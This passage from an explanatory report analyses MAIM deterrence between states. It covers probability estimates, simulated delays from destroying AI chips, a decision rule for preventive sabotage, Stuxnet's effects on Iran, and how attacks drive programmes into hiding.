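| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | Some of China's nuclear weapons would probably survive any attempt to disable them |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China fears retaliation, and may hope to copy or steal the American model instead |
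| If so, the United States backs down | about 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step fairly likely and still expect MAIM to fail.

Delaney also notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little chance of competing in AI. He expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also agree to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

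### How much delay destroyed chips would buy

One analyst has simulated how far attacks on AI chips would set back the United States or China. The simulation starts from a forecast of the world's compute and divides it between countries and data centres using Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at 14%, but the analyst lowers it to 9% by the time of the attack because he expects tighter export controls. The simulation takes the pace of algorithmic improvement from a model by the AI Futures Project. It then removes part of a country's compute and calculates how much later that country's best developer would reach superintelligence.

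In the analyst's scenarios, destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing chips caused surprisingly little delay, because the country soon installed more than it had lost. Also stopping the production of new chips made the delay much longer, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The analyst suggests thinking of such attacks as causing a delay of one to five years.

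A simplified calculation shows why replacement matters. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to have 250 a year from now. An attack destroys 90 units, but the 150 new ones still arrive, so the country has 160 after a year and reaches 250 about four months late. If the attack also cuts the supply of new chips by 90%, the country reaches 250 units two and a half years late. The next table repeats this calculation for other rates of growth, giving the delay in reaching the compute that the country had planned to have a year after the attack.

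| Planned growth in compute | Delay if 90% of chips are lost | Delay if new supply also falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| 4 times a year | 2 months | 1.7 years |

The faster a country is building, the less time an attack buys. Better algorithms shorten the delay further.

The government could also give most of the surviving chips to its best developer. Suppose this developer had 20 of the country's 100 units and used 37% of them to serve customers, the simulation's figure, leaving 12.6 for research. After an attack that left the country with 10 units, the government could give the developer 9 of them, all for research. The country would have lost 90% of its compute, but its leading project would have lost less than a third of its research compute. If the attack destroyed half of the country's chips, the project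 could end up with more than three times as much research compute as before. In some of the simulation's milder scenarios, the attack brought superintelligence closer.

These results depend heavily on what happens after the attack. The simulation assumes that the country keeps building at the planned rate, although private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy was bombing. Repeated attacks on new sites would lengthen the delay considerably, but would amount to a long war. The simulation also leaves out the loss of researchers, damage to the electricity supply, and the economic effects of a wider war. However, it assumes that the attacker can destroy the compute it targets. Dozens of well-defended sites in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely hard to reach, especially for China, whose forces are less able to operate far from home.

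### When an attack pays

A government deciding whether to sabotage a project has to weigh the cost of acting against the harm it might prevent. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if the project succeeds, q the chance that sabotage averts that loss, and C the cost of acting, including retaliation. Sabotage is worth the cost only if pqL is greater than C, which means:

p > C ÷ (qL)

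With L at 100, the lowest probability that would justify sabotage is:

| Chance that sabotage averts the loss (q) | If acting costs 10 | If acting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 40% | never |
| 0.1 | never | never |

At q = 0.1 and C = 10, a government that was certain of the threat would still only break even. A q this low is quite possible when sabotage can only delay a project. If an attack has a 50% chance of working, and a successful attack causes a long enough delay to prevent the loss only one time in five, q is 0.1.

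Following the rule can also mean attacking a country that is probably innocent. In the earlier example, one suspicious chip order raised the probability of a covert programme from 5% to about 30%. That exceeds the 20% threshold, but about seven in ten countries attacked on this evidence would have no programme.

Waiting for a second sign would usually be better. If q stays at 0.5, attacking after one sign has an expected value of 4.8, while attacking only after two independent signs has an expected value of 8.8. But the programme may become harder to stop in the meantime. If q would fall below about 0.33 by the time a second sign could appear, attacking at once has the higher expected value. This illustrates Arnold's concern about rapid progress, which is that a government may act on weaker evidence when it thinks it has less time.

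Leaders' beliefs about L matter just as much. If they think the loss would be 1,000 instead of 100, an attack with C = 10 seems worthwhile on a 10% suspicion, even at q = 0.1. But between nuclear powers C could also be enormous, and a government that included only the first attack in C would strike far too readily.

### When arming is hard to see

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why states fight preventive wars over unfinished weapons. Earlier theories held that a state may attack a rival whose power is growing quickly because the rival can't credibly promise not to use that power later. Debs and Monteiro point out that most sudden shifts in power happen because a state has chosen to build weapons. If other states can see that choice, they can deter it by threatening war. Perfect visibility therefore leads to peace, as supporters of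 MAIM hope.

A state that might escape detection may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and present its rivals with the finished product. The rivals know this, so they may attack without proof that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. They also find that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that isn't arming.

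The decision rule helps explain why. Suppose q is 0.5, the threshold is 20%, and a state would not build if it were certain to be attacked. If more than 20% of suspected states had programmes, their rivals would always attack, so fewer states would build. If fewer than 20% did, rivals would never attack, so more states would build. The share therefore settles at 20%, which means that four out of five attacks on unproven suspects hit a state with no programme. If better methods of attack raise q to 1, the threshold falls to 10%. Fewer states then build in secret, but nine out of ten such attacks hit a state with no programme.

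If states get better at sabotage but not at intelligence, MAIM could therefore become more dangerous for countries that have obeyed it. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections partly to prevent mistaken sabotage of compliant countries, but they expect the threat of sabotage to come first and persuade states to accept inspections.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known covert sabotage of a secret weapons effort is the Stuxnet worm's attack on Natanz. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created the worm, though neither has officially admitted this. For months, Iran's engineers reportedly blamed the breakdowns it caused on bad parts and their own mistakes.

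The worm was discovered because it spread too far. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus found it while investigating why an Iranian customer's computers kept restarting. Specialists in several countries then analysed the program, and by the autumn some of them had concluded that its target was probably Iran's nuclear programme. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

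Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about six months, while officials in the Obama administration claimed 18 months to two years, according to the New York Times. Outside experts doubted the higher figure because Iran replaced the broken machines quickly and its output of enriched uranium recovered. MIRI says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Axelrod and Iliev's figure is 20% (1,000 out of 5,000), but the difference may come from whether idle centrifuges are counted, since Natanz had nearly 9,000 installed and many weren't running.

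Iran went on to expand the programme and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. It also built up its hacking forces. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on banks in the United States. Stuxnet probably encouraged this, though Iran was also responding to sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, thirteen times as many as the worm had damaged. It began to exceed the agreement's limits after the United States left it in 2018.

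Covert sabotage might delay an AI project even less. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy once they notice a problem. Sabotage also can't deter developers who mistake it for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can be deterred without knowing who attacked it, but it must know that it was attacked. While Stuxnet remained secret, it could slow Iran down but couldn't deter it, and once Iran knew about the attack, it could protect its machines.

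### Driving programmes into hiding

In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq continued its work in secret and turned to enriching uranium, partly with the calutrons that foreign analysts failed to notice before the Gulf War. Historians still argue whether the bombing slowed Iraq down or made Saddam Hussein more determined, but the later programme was much harder to detect. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, presumably because it feared air strikes.

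Attacks can also end inspectors' access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

A state that feared for its AI projects could likewise spread them over more sites, protect them better and put the military in charge. It might also cut back what its researchers publish. CSIS suggests that keeping its AI secret could help China avoid a clash before it is ready.

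Hendrycks and Khoja think there are limits to how well a state can protect its data centres, because the largest ones produce too much heat to put underground easily and protecting them would slow a project down. This argument applies more strongly to a project at the frontier than to one that needs only a dangerous hacking model, which could use a much smaller site.

Supporters and critics of MAIM give governments nearly opposite advice about hiding their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting a project too heavily could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney takes this reasoning further, noting that a government that wants MAIM to work might deliberately choose weaker security than it could achieve so that rivals can see what it is doing. The same weakness would also let those rivals steal the model.

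Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the infrastructure so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems resilient enough to discourage an attack. Such measures would give a government less reason to strike in a panic, but they would also make a secret programme easier to conceal. A country with hundreds of protected and unmarked sites could use one of them for a project its rivals didn't know existed.

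Hiding a programme raises the certainty a rival needs before attacking and makes that certainty harder to reach. If hiding lowers q from 0.5 to 0.2, the rival needs to be more than 50% sure before an attack costing 10 is worthwhile. In the chip-order example, hiding cut the estimate after one sign from about 30% to just under 10%. A well-hidden programme is therefore safer from attack, but if a government expects its rival's work to go into hiding soon, it has a reason to attack while it can still find the programme.
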